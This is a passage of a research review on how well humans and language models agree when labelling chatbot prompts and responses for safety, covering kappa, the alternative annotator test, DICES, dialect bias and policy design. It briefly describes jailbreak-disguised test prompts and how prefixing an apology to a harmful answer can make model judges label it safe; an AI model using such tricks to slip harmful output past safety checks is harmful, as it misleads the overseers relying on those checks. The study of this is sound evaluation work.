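Researchers often describe kappa values using the Landis and Koch scale, in which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged the boundaries were arbitrary. The scale also doesn't transfer to AC1, as *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (2025) warns, because the same labels usually produce a higher AC1 than kappa when one answer is rare.

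On this scale, human agreement on safety labels ranges from almost perfect to barely fair. SimpleSafetyTests is near the top, at 0.83. Agreement was lower on WildGuardTest, the human-labelled test set released with the guard model WildGuard. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) had three people answer three questions about each of 1,725 prompt-response pairs. Fleiss' kappa was 0.55 for whether the prompt was harmful, 0.72 for whether the response was a refusal, and 0.50 for whether the response was harmful.

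Much of the gap probably comes from the material. SimpleSafetyTests has 100 prompts that its team wrote to be unmistakably dangerous, such as a request for instructions to make a bomb. The annotators only had to decide whether a chatbot's answer was unsafe, and some answers were one-line refusals. They had training in labelling dangerous content, and the team had revised the guidelines over several rounds to settle edge cases. The guidelines were also "prescriptive", meaning annotators had to apply the written rules rather than their own opinions.

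WildGuardTest was bound to be harder to agree on. It includes harmless prompts with alarming wording, like a question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). Many of its prompts, both harmful and harmless, are disguised with jailbreak tactics taken from real conversations. Annotators could also answer "unsure", which counts as disagreement with anyone who chose a definite label.

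The three WildGuardTest figures are easier to compare with each other because they cover the same items. Agreement was highest on refusal, perhaps because annotators can usually tell from the text whether the chatbot declined, though they may disagree about an answer that complies but includes many warnings. To judge harm, they have to imagine what someone might do with the text. The three labels may also have had different base rates, which could account for part of the difference.

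Pairs of annotators agreed on 96.1% of items in ToxicChat, under the assumption made earlier, and on 94.4% in SimpleSafetyTests. Kappa was nevertheless lower for ToxicChat (0.71) than for SimpleSafetyTests (0.83), because the base rate of toxic items was almost three times as high in SimpleSafetyTests.

Omar and colleagues computed alpha for two more datasets of conversations with chatbots. Alpha was 0.72 for ConvAbuse, where annotators rated how abusive a conversation was on five levels. It was 0.20 for DICES-350, where 123 people from diverse backgrounds judged the safety of the same 350 conversations. Agreement among people of the same age, gender, education or race was about as low, between 0.14 and 0.25.

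### Agreement and being right

Researchers need to measure separately how much people agree with each other, how much a model agrees with them, and how often the model is correct. High agreement between people does not show that a model agrees with them, and a model that agrees with them can still be wrong. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* gives the usual terms, which are "reliability" for agreement between raters and "validity" for agreement with a gold standard, an answer that everyone accepts as correct.

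Annotators can agree with each other and still be wrong. In Berlin and Swanda's piracy cases, the three annotators who overlooked the written rule all chose the same wrong label. Scoring a model by its agreement with the majority would have rewarded it for repeating that mistake and penalized it for following the rule.

In practice, accuracy and agreement are often the same measurement, because the reference label comes from a vote among people. A model's "accuracy" then measures its agreement with annotators, and shows that the model is correct only to the extent that they were. Models can also influence the reference labels. Lin and colleagues used GPT-4 to recheck the prompts that they had marked as harmless, and Rao and colleagues ran GPT-4 on WildGuardTest and inspected the items where its answer differed from the human label. These checks probably removed some errors, but they also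 mean that neither dataset is a fully independent test of GPT-4.

A model's rate of agreement with the majority vote is hard to interpret without knowing how often a human annotator agrees with it. In SimpleSafetyTests, 250 of the 9,000 individual labels went against the majority, so the average annotator matched it 97.2% of the time. WildGuardTest's response labels have a kappa of 0.50, which would correspond to a match rate of about 87.5% if half the responses were harmful and nobody answered "unsure". A model that matched the majority on 90% of items would do worse than the average annotator on SimpleSafetyTests but, under those assumptions, better than the average annotator on WildGuardTest. The comparison slightly favors the annotators, because each person's own vote helps decide the majority.

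### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed a procedure that compares the model with each person directly. To pass, the model has to match the remaining annotators about as well as the person it would replace. The steps are:

1. At least three people label the same random sample of items, and the model labels it too. The paper recommends 50 to 100 items.
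2. The researcher sets one person aside. For each item, the researcher calculates what share of the remaining people chose the model's label, and what share chose the absent person's label.
3. The model gets a point if its share is at least as high as the person's, and the person gets a point if theirs is at least as high as the model's. Both get a point for a tie. Dividing by the number of items gives two scores, ρ_f for the model and ρ_h for the person.
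4. A paired t-test checks whether ρ_f is significantly greater than ρ_h − ε. The margin ε is an allowance for the lower cost of the model. The paper suggests 0.1 if the people are crowdworkers, 0.15 if they are skilled annotators and 0.2 if they are experts.
5. The researcher repeats this for every person and corrects for having run several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

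Suppose three people and a model label 100 prompts as toxic or not. One person is set aside, and the other two agree with only the model on 6 prompts and with only that person on 9. The remaining 85 are ties, either because the model and the person gave the same label or because the other two disagreed with each other. The model scores 0.91 and the person 0.94. With the margin of 0.15 used for skilled annotators, a difference of 0.03 is small enough for the model to win (p ≈ 0.001). If the results for the other two people are similar, the model can replace skilled annotators. It cannot replace crowdworkers, because their margin is 0.1, which gives a p of about 0.04, and that is not significant after the correction for multiple comparisons.

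That is a concern because the researcher chooses the margin, ε. In their experiments, Calderon and colleagues found that nearly every model passed when ε was above 0.3 and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05. They defend the larger margin for experts because experts cost more and are harder to find. That reasoning makes sense for a research budget, but it is less persuasive for labels on, say, weapons instructions, where the developer hired experts because mistakes have serious consequences.

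A worse problem, which the paper acknowledges, is that when one label is rare, a model can pass by always giving the common answer. In ToxicChat's trial, a program that labelled every prompt "not toxic" would differ from a given annotator only on the roughly 52 prompts that the annotator flagged. Even if the annotator scored better on all of those, the difference in scores would be 0.072. With 720 prompts, that is significantly below the strictest recommended margin of 0.1, so the program would pass.

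Calderon and colleagues address this by weighting each item by the inverse of how common its label is, using the majority label among the remaining annotators. Toxic items then count for as much in total as harmless ones, so a program that never flags anything is wrong on items carrying half the weight. Weighting requires a larger sample, however. With 100 prompts, 7 of them toxic, the weighted test has about as much information as 26 equally weighted items, which is below the paper's minimum of 30 for the t-test. A developer working with ordinary chatbot traffic would need several hundred labelled prompts, or a sample with extra toxic ones.

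### Can kappa include a model?

A more basic objection to using kappa with model annotators is that it treats raters as interchangeable. That assumption is reasonable for people with the same training and instructions, but a model's mistakes may follow a pattern that no person shares. Calderon and colleagues add that the developer's decision calls for comparing the model with the group, whereas kappa describes agreement within the group.

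Kappa is also symmetric, so it doesn't distinguish a model that flags too many prompts from one that flags too few. Suppose a person flags 5 prompts out of 100, and a model flags the same 5 and 20 more. They agree on 80% of the prompts, and kappa is 0.27. If the person instead flags 25 prompts and the model flags only 5 of those and no others, kappa is still 0.27. Assuming the person is right, the first model wrongly flags 20 harmless prompts, while the second misses 20 of the 25 toxic ones.

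Researchers can test whether the model is interchangeable with a human annotator. Omar and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Calderon's, draw a random set of items and take three human labels for each. They then replace one of the three, chosen at random, with the model's label, and calculate Krippendorff's alpha for both the all-human panel and the mixed one. They repeat this 300 times. The model passes if they can be 95% confident that it does not raise the panel's disagreement (1 − alpha) by more than a tenth. The largest acceptable fall in alpha is therefore 0.028 for ConvAbuse, where the human alpha is 0.72, and 0.08 for DICES-350, where it is 0.20.

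This version doesn't require the same people to label every item, so it suits crowdsourced data. About 100 items were often enough, although two-way labels such as "toxic" and "not toxic" need more. The 18 models passed the test in only 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 95 when each model used its best prompt. Omar and colleagues could compare the test's results with accuracy in only one dataset, a collection of images with independently known labels, which toxicity datasets rarely have. There, 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

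The test is unreliable when people barely agree with each other, because almost any annotator can then pass. In simulations, a model that labelled at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where alpha is at least 0.2, which DICES-350 just reaches. A model can also pass for the whole pool but fit part of it poorly. Four models passed on DICES-350 as a whole, but of these only Gemma-3-12B passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three narrowly failed among Latinx annotators.

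So the reply answers the objection about interchangeability on average, for a particular task and pool of people. It does not cover mistakes that the model and the people share. If both the model and most annotators overlook piracy, the model still passes, because the mixed panel agrees as well as the human one.

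## How closely do model labels match human labels?

Models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other in the 2026 studies of chatbot data that measured both. Kappas still vary widely, from 0.33 to 0.72. Better models explain some of that spread, but so do harder texts and different ways of counting.

### GPT-4 and the DICES raters

*Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024), an early comparison, compared labels from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o with those of 112 human raters on DICES-350 (other papers on the dataset count 123 raters). The dataset contains 350 conversations in which crowdworkers discussed sensitive topics with LaMDA, an early Google chatbot. A second group of people judged LaMDA's responses, reaching an alpha of only 0.20. A response counted as unsafe if it met any of five criteria: harm, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation or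 increased polarisation.

Each model scored every conversation from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (definitely unsafe), and the researchers correlated these scores with the share of raters who had called the conversation unsafe. GPT-4 did best, with a correlation of 0.61, when it had to analyse the conversation before scoring it. For a fairer comparison with individual raters, the researchers also reduced its scores to a binary label, which gave a correlation of 0.59. About 81% of the raters had a lower correlation. GPT-4o matched the typical rater at 0.51, and GPT-3.5 was slightly lower at 0.48.

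GPT-4 predicted the group's opinion better than most of the raters did, but the raters disagreed so much that any one of them was a poor predictor. A model can also correlate well with human ratings and still flag far too many conversations, because correlation mostly reflects whether the model puts them in roughly the right order.

When GPT-4 disagreed with the raters, it tended to be more lenient about advice and stricter about prejudice. It rated 27 conversations safe that most raters called unsafe. In 17 of these, the user had asked for medical, legal, financial or personal advice and received a bland answer, such as a recommendation to communicate openly. GPT-4 also rated 21 conversations unsafe that most raters called safe. In 15 of these, the chatbot had either made a biased remark that the raters didn't mind, such as a positive stereotype, or failed to object to a prejudiced user.

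A developer who preferred the raters' view could probably correct both tendencies by adding a few sentences to the labelling policy. The raters may also have been following instructions that GPT-4 was not given, since the full DICES guidelines were not published.

### Chatbot comparisons from 2026

*Chain of Risk* (2026) compared two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, with three people. All five scored the severity of harm in 80 samples of chatbot reasoning and final answers, on a scale from 1 to 5. A model and a person gave the same score 84.7% of the time for reasoning and 86.7% for final answers. On every measure in the paper, the models agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other, although 80 samples are too few to reveal a small difference.

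A larger comparison gave a similar result. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people and a model labeled 1,050 prompt-response pairs, and all three gave the same label to 948 of them. The model's labels matched the first person's more closely than the second person's did.

Three other studies report lower agreement. *IndicSafe* (2026) compared GPT-4o with bilingual annotators on a safety benchmark for South Asia. *AICompanionBench* (2026) compared open models from the Llama and Qwen families with one person, on conversations with companion chatbots. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared a model with two experts on responses from chatbots acting as counsellors.

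| Study | Items compared | Human annotators | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---:|
| *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* | 1,050 prompt-response pairs | 2 | 0.72 |
| *IndicSafe* | 3,000 chatbot outputs | 18 | 0.64 |
| *AICompanionBench* | 2,123 conversations | 1 | 0.59 |
| *MHSafeEval* | Counselling responses | 2 | 0.33–0.39 |

A lower kappa in the table does not necessarily mean a worse model. The counselling study has the lowest kappa, yet its model agreed with the experts on 77.9% to 86.8% of responses and found more than 91% of those the experts considered harmful. Its kappa is low because one of the two answers was much more common than the other. The published figures imply that labelling at random at the same rates would have produced agreement of roughly 64% to 80%. The paper describes the result as strong alignment, while the kappa falls in the range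 usually called "fair". The descriptions differ because they rely on different measures of the same labels.

The choice of measure also affects the 0.72 at the top of the table, which is a Fleiss' kappa. The paper's preferred measure, Randolph's kappa, works like prevalence-adjusted kappa and gives 0.87, but the lower figure is more useful for someone collecting toxic examples.

The companion-chatbot figure reflects how the researchers chose the conversations. Models first screened 43,851 conversations, and the human reviewer saw only ones that at least four of six models had flagged. This screening removed the easy harmless conversations, on which almost any two annotators would agree. It also means the comparison can't reveal harm that most of the models missed, because the reviewer never saw those conversations.

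IndicSafe used four labels: safe, unsafe, refusal and ambiguous. Giving partial credit for near misses, such as "ambiguous" instead of "unsafe", raised kappa from 0.64 to 0.67. IndicSafe interprets this as a sign that many of the differences are borderline cases, but the increase is small, so near misses probably explain only part of the disagreement.

### The same texts divide people and models

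*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), a political science study, is a more detailed test of whether models and people are interchangeable. Its evidence about chatbot data is indirect, because the texts were political and the labels had little to do with toxicity. The study took one labelling task from each of 14 published studies, such as identifying negative campaigning or emotive rhetoric, and drew 100 texts for each. The three authors, all doctoral students, labelled every text without discussing them, and 13 models labelled the same texts from the same instructions.

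In the seven tasks where people agreed most with each other, their average alpha was 0.61. The models' agreement with people ranged from 0.47 to 0.64, excluding Mistral 7B, the oldest model, which did worse. In the other seven tasks, agreement among people was 0.28, and the same models' agreement with people ranged from 0.29 to 0.44.

Models and people also had trouble with the same texts. In the seven easier tasks, the models matched the third coder 89% of the time on average when the other two coders agreed on a text, but only 66% of the time when those two disagreed. The models also disagreed more with each other on the texts where the two coders disagreed.

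Clearer instructions helped both human annotators and models. For one task, revised instructions raised agreement among humans from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached 0.54 to 0.64. But two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the revised instructions, which were longer.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that there is little reason to prefer careful human coding for quality alone. But their coders had no training or practice round, and the researchers acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree better. The conclusion is better supported for crowdworkers, who label many safety datasets. The 165 crowdworkers in the study agreed with the coders less than the models did.

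Models and human annotators both look less reliable on social media posts, though this evidence is also indirect because the posts aren't requests to a chatbot. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026) had six models label 97,696 posts about the 2024 US election, and 34 crowdworkers label 1,000 of them, with three labels per post. Of the five categories, hate speech is closest to toxicity. The models' kappa with the human majority on hate speech ranged from 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.46 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.56 to 0.62 for conspiracy theories.

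Pairs of crowdworkers averaged only 0.32 on hate speech and 0.43 on conspiracy theories. The comparison flatters the models somewhat, because a majority of three people is steadier than any one of them. But the paper's summary flatters the people. It gives human agreement as an alpha of 0.62, which is the average for the best-agreeing group of workers in each category. Across all groups, alpha for hate speech was 0.18. (The published kappas for sensationalism and satire are identical for all six models, which looks like a copying error, so they are best ignored.)

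The six models agreed with each other (average kappa of 0.62 on hate speech) much more than they agreed with people. They are consistent, but they could be making the same mistakes.

### Why responses are harder to label

Models supplied all the labels in BabelSafe, a safety benchmark covering 13 language settings. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (*BABELSAFE*, 2026) extracted rules from each region's AI regulations, wrote prompts and responses that followed or broke them, and asked five models whether each text violated its rule. "Toxic" here means violating that rule. They kept an item only if at least four models agreed.

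To check the models' labels, ten speakers of the relevant language labeled each item in a sample of 1,040, which had 20 items of each of four types in every language setting. Of the 10,400 human labels, 81.6% matched the models' label. The match was 88.1% for simple prompts, 82.8% both for prompts disguised as professional requests and for prompts with an added attack meant to fool a guard model, and 72.6% for responses.

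Much of the gap comes from how BabelSafe made its responses. A mildly safety-trained model wrote the unsafe ones, so they broke the rule without sounding malicious. For the safe ones, BabelSafe instructed the writing model not to use phrases such as "I cannot" and to seem helpful before steering the user elsewhere, which removed the easiest clue that a response was safe. In WildGuardTest, people agreed far more on whether a response was a refusal than on whether it was harmful, but BabelSafe's annotators had no plain refusals to recognise.

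The human and model annotators may also have labelled responses without seeing the user's question. The prompt for the labelling models has slots for the text and the rule but not for the question, and the human annotators received the text, its risk category and the rule. Whether a list of chemicals seems harmful can depend on whether the user wanted to clean an oven or hurt someone.

Showing annotators the question can also cause problems, because they may base the label on the question instead of the response. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that some DICES raters had judged the whole exchange when the task was to judge the chatbot's final response. A prompt's label is a poor substitute for judging the response. In the study of 1,050 prompt-response pairs, the prompt's label matched one person's label for the exchange only 61% of the time and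 the other's 57%.

Some of the disagreement in BabelSafe was individual error, which voting removed. When Zhao and colleagues took the majority of the ten annotators for each response, agreement with the models' labels rose from 72.6% to 82.7%, or 215 of 260 responses. The majority would have agreed on about 89% if every response had been equally hard and the annotators had erred independently, so the disagreement was concentrated in particular responses. At least half the annotators rejected the models' label on each of the remaining 45, and more careful reading by individuals may not have settled those.

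The human check also covered only items that the models had classified fairly clearly, so agreement on an unfiltered set would probably be lower. But few real chatbot responses are as deliberately borderline as these, so 72.6% is a poor estimate of agreement on ordinary traffic.

### Rankings of harm and a test in 28 languages

Two studies with older models found weaker agreement. In the first, *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?*, Atil, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had 17 pairs of graduate students compare three small chatbots' answers to each provocative prompt. The students ranked the harmful answers from least to most harmful and marked the rest as harmless. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B did the same for 984 prompts.

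The study measured agreement with rank-biased overlap, which compares two rankings on a scale from 0 to 1. This measure doesn't correct for chance agreement, so its values can't be compared with kappa values. Overlap with the students' rankings was 0.60 for Sonnet, 0.57 for GPT-4o and 0.53 for Llama. Overlap between the models' own rankings was higher, from 0.70 to 0.79.

The paper concludes that models are not yet on a par with people, but its data are less clear. On the 85 prompts whose answers two experts also ranked, the students' overlap was 0.66 with the experts and 0.67 with Sonnet. Sonnet's overlap with the experts was lower, at 0.57, which is better evidence for the paper's conclusion. The models also called fewer answers harmful than the people did. In the closest match, students found harm in 61% of one chatbot's answers and Sonnet in 56%. For a safety dataset, missing harmful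 answers is more worrying than flagging safe ones, because the missed answers would go into training as safe examples.

The second study, *RTP-LX* by de Wynter, Watts and colleagues, covers about 1,100 toxic prompts in each of 28 languages. Most were sentence openings from Reddit that translators had adapted to the local culture, so they too are indirect evidence about requests to chatbots. Three people per language rated each text for overall toxicity and seven specific harms. Ten models did the same in May 2024.

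The models did acceptably by percent agreement, and Llama Guard did best. But Llama Guard came second to last by weighted kappa, which gives no credit for repeating the most common label. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest weighted kappa, but it was 0.22 below the 0.62 between people.

None of these models is current, and stronger ones would presumably do better, but general ability is an unreliable guide to agreement with human labels. In RTP-LX, newer versions of a model improved on older ones, but a larger model of the same version did not reliably beat a smaller one. GPT-4o matched the DICES raters less well than the older GPT-4. On the election posts, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the newest of the six models and had the lowest agreement on hate speech and conspiracy theories. Past a basic level of competence, a model's agreement with a particular group of people seems to depend on whether its threshold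 for applying a label matches theirs.

### Reassuring phrases around a harmful answer

An average agreement score can hide errors that a model makes repeatedly, such as being misled by a response's tone. Suppose a user asks for ten tweets claiming that aircraft are spraying the public with chemicals, and the chatbot writes them after saying "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this." A model annotator may label the response harmless because of the apology, even though the tweets are just as misleading with it.

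Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, used this example in a test of 11 models. They showed each model an answer and a copy of it that began with an apology, and asked which was safer or whether they were equal. The correct reply was always "equal". For each model, they calculated the share of comparisons the apologetic copy won minus the share the original won. The difference was 97 percentage points for GPT-4 Turbo and 83 for GPT-4o. It was almost zero for Command R Plus and −49 for the smaller Command R, which chose the original more often.

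The effect was smaller in a more realistic test, where the models compared answers from two different chatbots. Adding apologies to one chatbot's answers changed its win rate by up to 15 percentage points.

Real refusals often start with an apology, so a model that relies on apologies when labelling will usually be right. Comparing its labels with human labels won't ordinarily reveal this reliance, because the human-labelled data contain the same pattern. In the experiment, the models agreed with the human majority on 62% to 71% of comparisons, and those that agreed most were not consistently the least misled by apologies. A developer can test for the problem by adding an apology to answers known to be harmful and checking whether the labels change.

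These were models from 2023 and 2024 that chose between two answers, whereas a model annotator usually labels one at a time. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested eight automatic judges on single replies and found that added phrases barely affected most of them, though a few had specific weaknesses. Sensitivity to added phrases matters more in a system such as GLiGuard, which treats a detected refusal as proof of safety, because an apology added to a harmful answer could trigger the refusal detector and get the answer labelled safe.

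### Harm that depends on context or culture

The models in RTP-LX were good at recognising insults, violence and sexual content but bad at spotting microaggressions, which are subtle slights such as asking someone "where are you really from?" That question contains no offensive word, and whether it is a slight depends on who asks it and why. On the three-point scales for specific harms, the models tended to rate harms as either absent or blatant and rarely used the middle option.

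Cultural differences cause similar problems. A question about the role of a monarch is harmless in most countries, but in Thailand, where criticism of the royal family can have legal consequences, it could lead a chatbot to produce text that many readers would find offensive. Native speakers wrote 50 to 100 prompts like this for most languages, without swearing and with meanings that were hard to translate. A list of offensive words caught even fewer of these than of the adapted Reddit prompts, so an annotator has to understand the text.

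Making a model flag text more readily would not solve this, because several of the models already flagged harmless text too often. Gemma 2B flagged up to 40% of the harmless sentence endings that the translators wrote.

Writing the local rule into the prompt is more promising. BabelSafe did this, and human-model agreement on the difficult responses varied little by language, from 69.5% in Italian to 75.0% in Chinese. However, its languages are all widely used online, and agreement in RTP-LX was lowest for languages with less online data. A written rule also helps only if somebody knows the local sensitivity well enough to write it down.

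### Quoted slurs and dialect

If a user pastes in an abusive message containing a slur and asks how to reply, a model that reacts to the slur alone will label the prompt toxic, even though the user hasn't abused anyone. GPT-5.4 Nano made this kind of mistake in Berlin and Swanda's tests when it treated discussion of stereotypes as hate speech.

Slurs that a community has reclaimed are even harder to label, because their meaning depends on the speaker. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) audits how models label such slurs, asking them to tell derogatory uses from reclaimed ones and to identify contexts such as quotation, counter-speech and discussion of the word itself. One of its prompts tells the model to assume that the author belongs to the community, but a model annotator working on real traffic usually can't tell whether this is true. Even knowing this may not be enough, since *IYKYK (But AI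 Doesn't)* (2026) found that members of the same community differ in their attitudes to reclaimed words, which automated moderation fails to capture. Both studies concern online posts, so they are only indirect evidence about chatbot prompts.

Dialect can raise a message's toxicity score even when the message contains no offensive words. For *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) wrote 20 short messages expressing frustration or confrontation, each in Standard American English and in African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The two versions had the same content and differed only in grammar, for example in using "ain't" or leaving out a form of "to be". Of 19 models tested between January and March 2026, 18 labeled the AAVE version toxic more often. The average gap was 9.1 percentage points.

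The messages were few and artificial. The models also worked from a short task description, so a detailed labelling policy might reduce the gap. But the gap was in the same direction for nearly all the models, which came from nine organisations, so switching models is unlikely to remove the bias. Bias can also enter training through reward models, which score a chatbot's answers. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that these models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on texts in African American Language.

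Comparing a model's labels with human labels may not reveal this bias, because people share it. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts a 2019 study in which classifiers trained on human labels were up to twice as likely to call tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Annotators in that study were less likely to call a tweet offensive once they knew its probable dialect. Testing a model with pairs of messages like Törnberg's doesn't depend on human labels, because both versions should receive the same label, whatever it is.

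## Why do annotators disagree, and whose judgement should the label record?

Two annotators may label the same text differently because one misunderstood the task, the policy is unclear, or they disagree about what is harmful. A majority vote treats these causes alike. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues argue that developers should identify the cause before settling the disagreement, since each needs a different remedy.

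### Mistakes, unclear rules and different values

Most of their examples come from DICES-350, whose raters were asked to judge a chatbot's last reply to a user who was trying to provoke it. Some raters called a conversation unsafe whenever the user had written something harmful, even if the reply was fine. These raters did the task incorrectly, and the remedy is clearer instructions, better training and checks on annotators' work.

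Other raters did judge the reply, but the policy didn't specify whether the chatbot could change the subject instead of rejecting a harmful remark. When the chatbot did this, some raters thought it let the remark pass. Some also objected when the chatbot asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic, because the question invited the user to continue. Google's safety experts had labelled these replies safe. More rater training wouldn't help here. Somebody has to decide whether changing the subject is good enough and add that to the policy.

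Raters' values differed between groups. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by an ice wall. The chatbot responded warmly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Most Millennial raters considered this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Political views can matter too. When Wang and colleagues had crowdworkers label posts about the US election, conservatives applied the label "hate speech" more often than other workers did and "speculation" less often. For disagreements like these, Oesterling and colleagues recommend deliberating about how to take the different views into account.

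It is hard to tell whether annotators disagree because the policy's wording is unclear or because their values differ. The flat-Earth reply, for example, also changes the subject, which the researchers elsewhere treat as a gap in the policy. They acknowledge the overlap and point out that clarifying a policy often means choosing between values. A written ruling settles both kinds of case for the annotator, but the two kinds differ in who should have a say in the ruling.

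### Working out an annotator's rules from the labels

Researchers could ask annotators to explain every label, but that is expensive, and neither people nor language models reliably describe how they reached a decision. Oesterling and colleagues instead inferred each annotator's rules from the labels:

1. GPT-4o went through BeaverTails and listed the words and phrases in each text that were relevant to safety. The researchers removed near-duplicates and merged similar phrases, so "bullets" and "gunpowder" became "ammunition". This left 483 concepts.
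2. A program compared every text with every concept and kept the closest matches, about ten per text. The concepts record only what a text mentions. A text can match "weaponry" whether it condemns weapons or explains how to build them.
3. For each annotator, the researchers fitted a simple model that predicts the label from the concepts. It treats every text as safe by default, and concepts can only count towards "unsafe". In one version each concept has a weight and the weights add up. The other version is a list of rules, and a text is unsafe if it meets any of them.
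4. To check that the concepts mattered to the annotator, GPT-4o edited texts that the annotator had labelled unsafe, changing as little as possible to remove the concepts behind the fitted model's prediction. The annotator then labelled the edited text.

The rules fitted to GPT-4o's own labels classify a text as unsafe if, for example, it matches "weaponry" or both "substances" and "drug consumption methods".

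The paper reports an accuracy of over 80% for model annotators, but that figure holds for only some of them. With the weighted version, accuracy was 73% to 82% on BeaverTails and 74% to 79% on WildGuardMix, a second safety dataset. Accuracy also overstates performance when an annotator labels most texts safe. On WildGuardMix, the rule lists identified only 48% to 62% of the texts that the model annotators had labelled unsafe. The fitted models are therefore useful for noticing a difference between annotators but too crude to replace one.

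Comparing the fitted models did reveal differences that the researchers had planted. GPT-4o labelled the texts twice, first with instructions to treat weapons as safe and then with instructions to treat drugs as safe. The concepts found only in the first model all concerned drugs, and those found only in the second all concerned weapons.

The edited texts gave more mixed results. The fitted model and the annotator agreed on most of them, but the edits varied in quality. In one good edit, GPT-4o changed advice on shipping a bomb to a friend into advice on shipping a gift. Sometimes, though, it only added a note that the text was fictional and left the harmful content in place. If the annotator changed its label after such an edit, the note may have been the reason.

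The same study measured how often model annotators disagree. Five models, two from OpenAI's GPT-4o family and three from Alibaba's Qwen family, labelled responses from the drugs and weapons part of the BeaverTails dataset. Any two of them gave conflicting labels on 10% to 20% of the items, and models from the same family also disagreed. An answer about how much drug mules earn per trip was among the texts that caused the most disagreement.

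Oesterling and colleagues infer that 3,000 to 6,000 labels could change if new people relabelled the data. That inference is weak because the models had no written policy, only an instruction to classify a text as "safe" or "unsafe", and much of the disagreement may come from that. Berlin and Swanda's long rule documents sharply reduced disagreement between newer models. However, an average can hide large differences between criteria. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compared models on six safety-related criteria and found that they contradicted each other much more on some than on others.

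### What DICES showed about groups of people

Most datasets have three to five labels per item, too few to show whether one group of people sees the item differently from another. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected more labels per item to make that comparison possible. For DICES-350, they aimed for 120 raters in the United States, with equal numbers in each combination of three age groups and four racial or ethnic groups. They recruited 123, each of whom rated all 350 conversations. A companion set has 990 conversations, each rated by 60 to 70 people from the United States and India.

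Raters answered 16 questions about possible problems with the reply, and a single "yes" made the overall rating "unsafe". The researchers removed 19 raters, including some who had worked suspiciously fast or given every conversation the same label. Of the 104 who remained, 49 belonged to Generation Z and 27 to Generation X or older, so the sample became less balanced by age. The racial groups stayed closer in size.

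A large panel can reveal how judgements of safety differ between groups of raters. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), 104 raters judged a conversation in which the user wrote "let's look for the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Of these raters, 61 called the conversation unsafe and 35 called it safe. Among Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters.

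With a typical panel of three, the label would depend heavily on who was on it. Three people drawn at random from the White raters would produce a majority for "unsafe" about 29% of the time, compared with about 79% for three drawn from the Black raters.

Homan and colleagues chose that example because it was striking, so they also analysed both DICES sets together, covering 252 raters and 1,340 conversations. Their statistical model allowed for differences in how strict the raters were and how bad the conversations were. Race alone had no clear effect on the ratings, and the effect of gender alone was uncertain. Age had a strong effect, with each generation giving about 35% fewer "safe" ratings than the next younger one. Some combinations of race and gender also mattered. East Asian women were about half as likely as White men to rate a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more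 likely than White raters of either gender to see a problem.

These differences explain only part of the disagreement. Letting the effect of race vary with gender, age and education raised the share of variation that the predictors explained from 28% to 30%. Omar and colleagues found that people in the same demographic group agreed with each other about as poorly as the whole pool did. A rater's group is therefore a weak guide to how they will judge a particular conversation, and a single label meant to represent "the view of Black raters" would hide a lot of disagreement among them.

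DICES also has labels from Google's own trust and safety experts, and these differ from the crowd's majority label on 34% of the conversations. The experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" on 30% of the conversations, and the reverse was true on 4%.

### Should a label apply a policy or record opinions?

The experts who supplied those labels also define the guidelines for Google's raters. The crowd disagreed with them on about a third of the conversations. These disagreements are crowd errors if a label is supposed to apply a policy, but if it is supposed to record what people think, they show how far the experts are from the public.

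*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive from descriptive annotation. In prescriptive annotation, the guidelines define the right answer, so a disagreement means that an annotator misapplied them or that the guidelines need rewriting. Descriptive annotation works like an opinion survey, and disagreement is part of what the dataset measures.

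The best argument for applying a policy is that a guard model has to make definite decisions. A company that has decided to block a certain kind of request needs labels that follow that decision, even if the annotators disagree with it. Outsiders can also read a written policy and object to a particular rule, which is much harder when the rule exists only as a pattern in thousands of votes.

People can follow such a policy, too. Röttger and colleagues divided 60 annotators into three groups and had each group label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.20 among annotators who gave their personal opinion, 0.15 among those given only a short definition of hate speech, and 0.78 among those given detailed guidelines. The short definition apparently left people relying on their own opinions, so a one-sentence labelling policy may not be enough.

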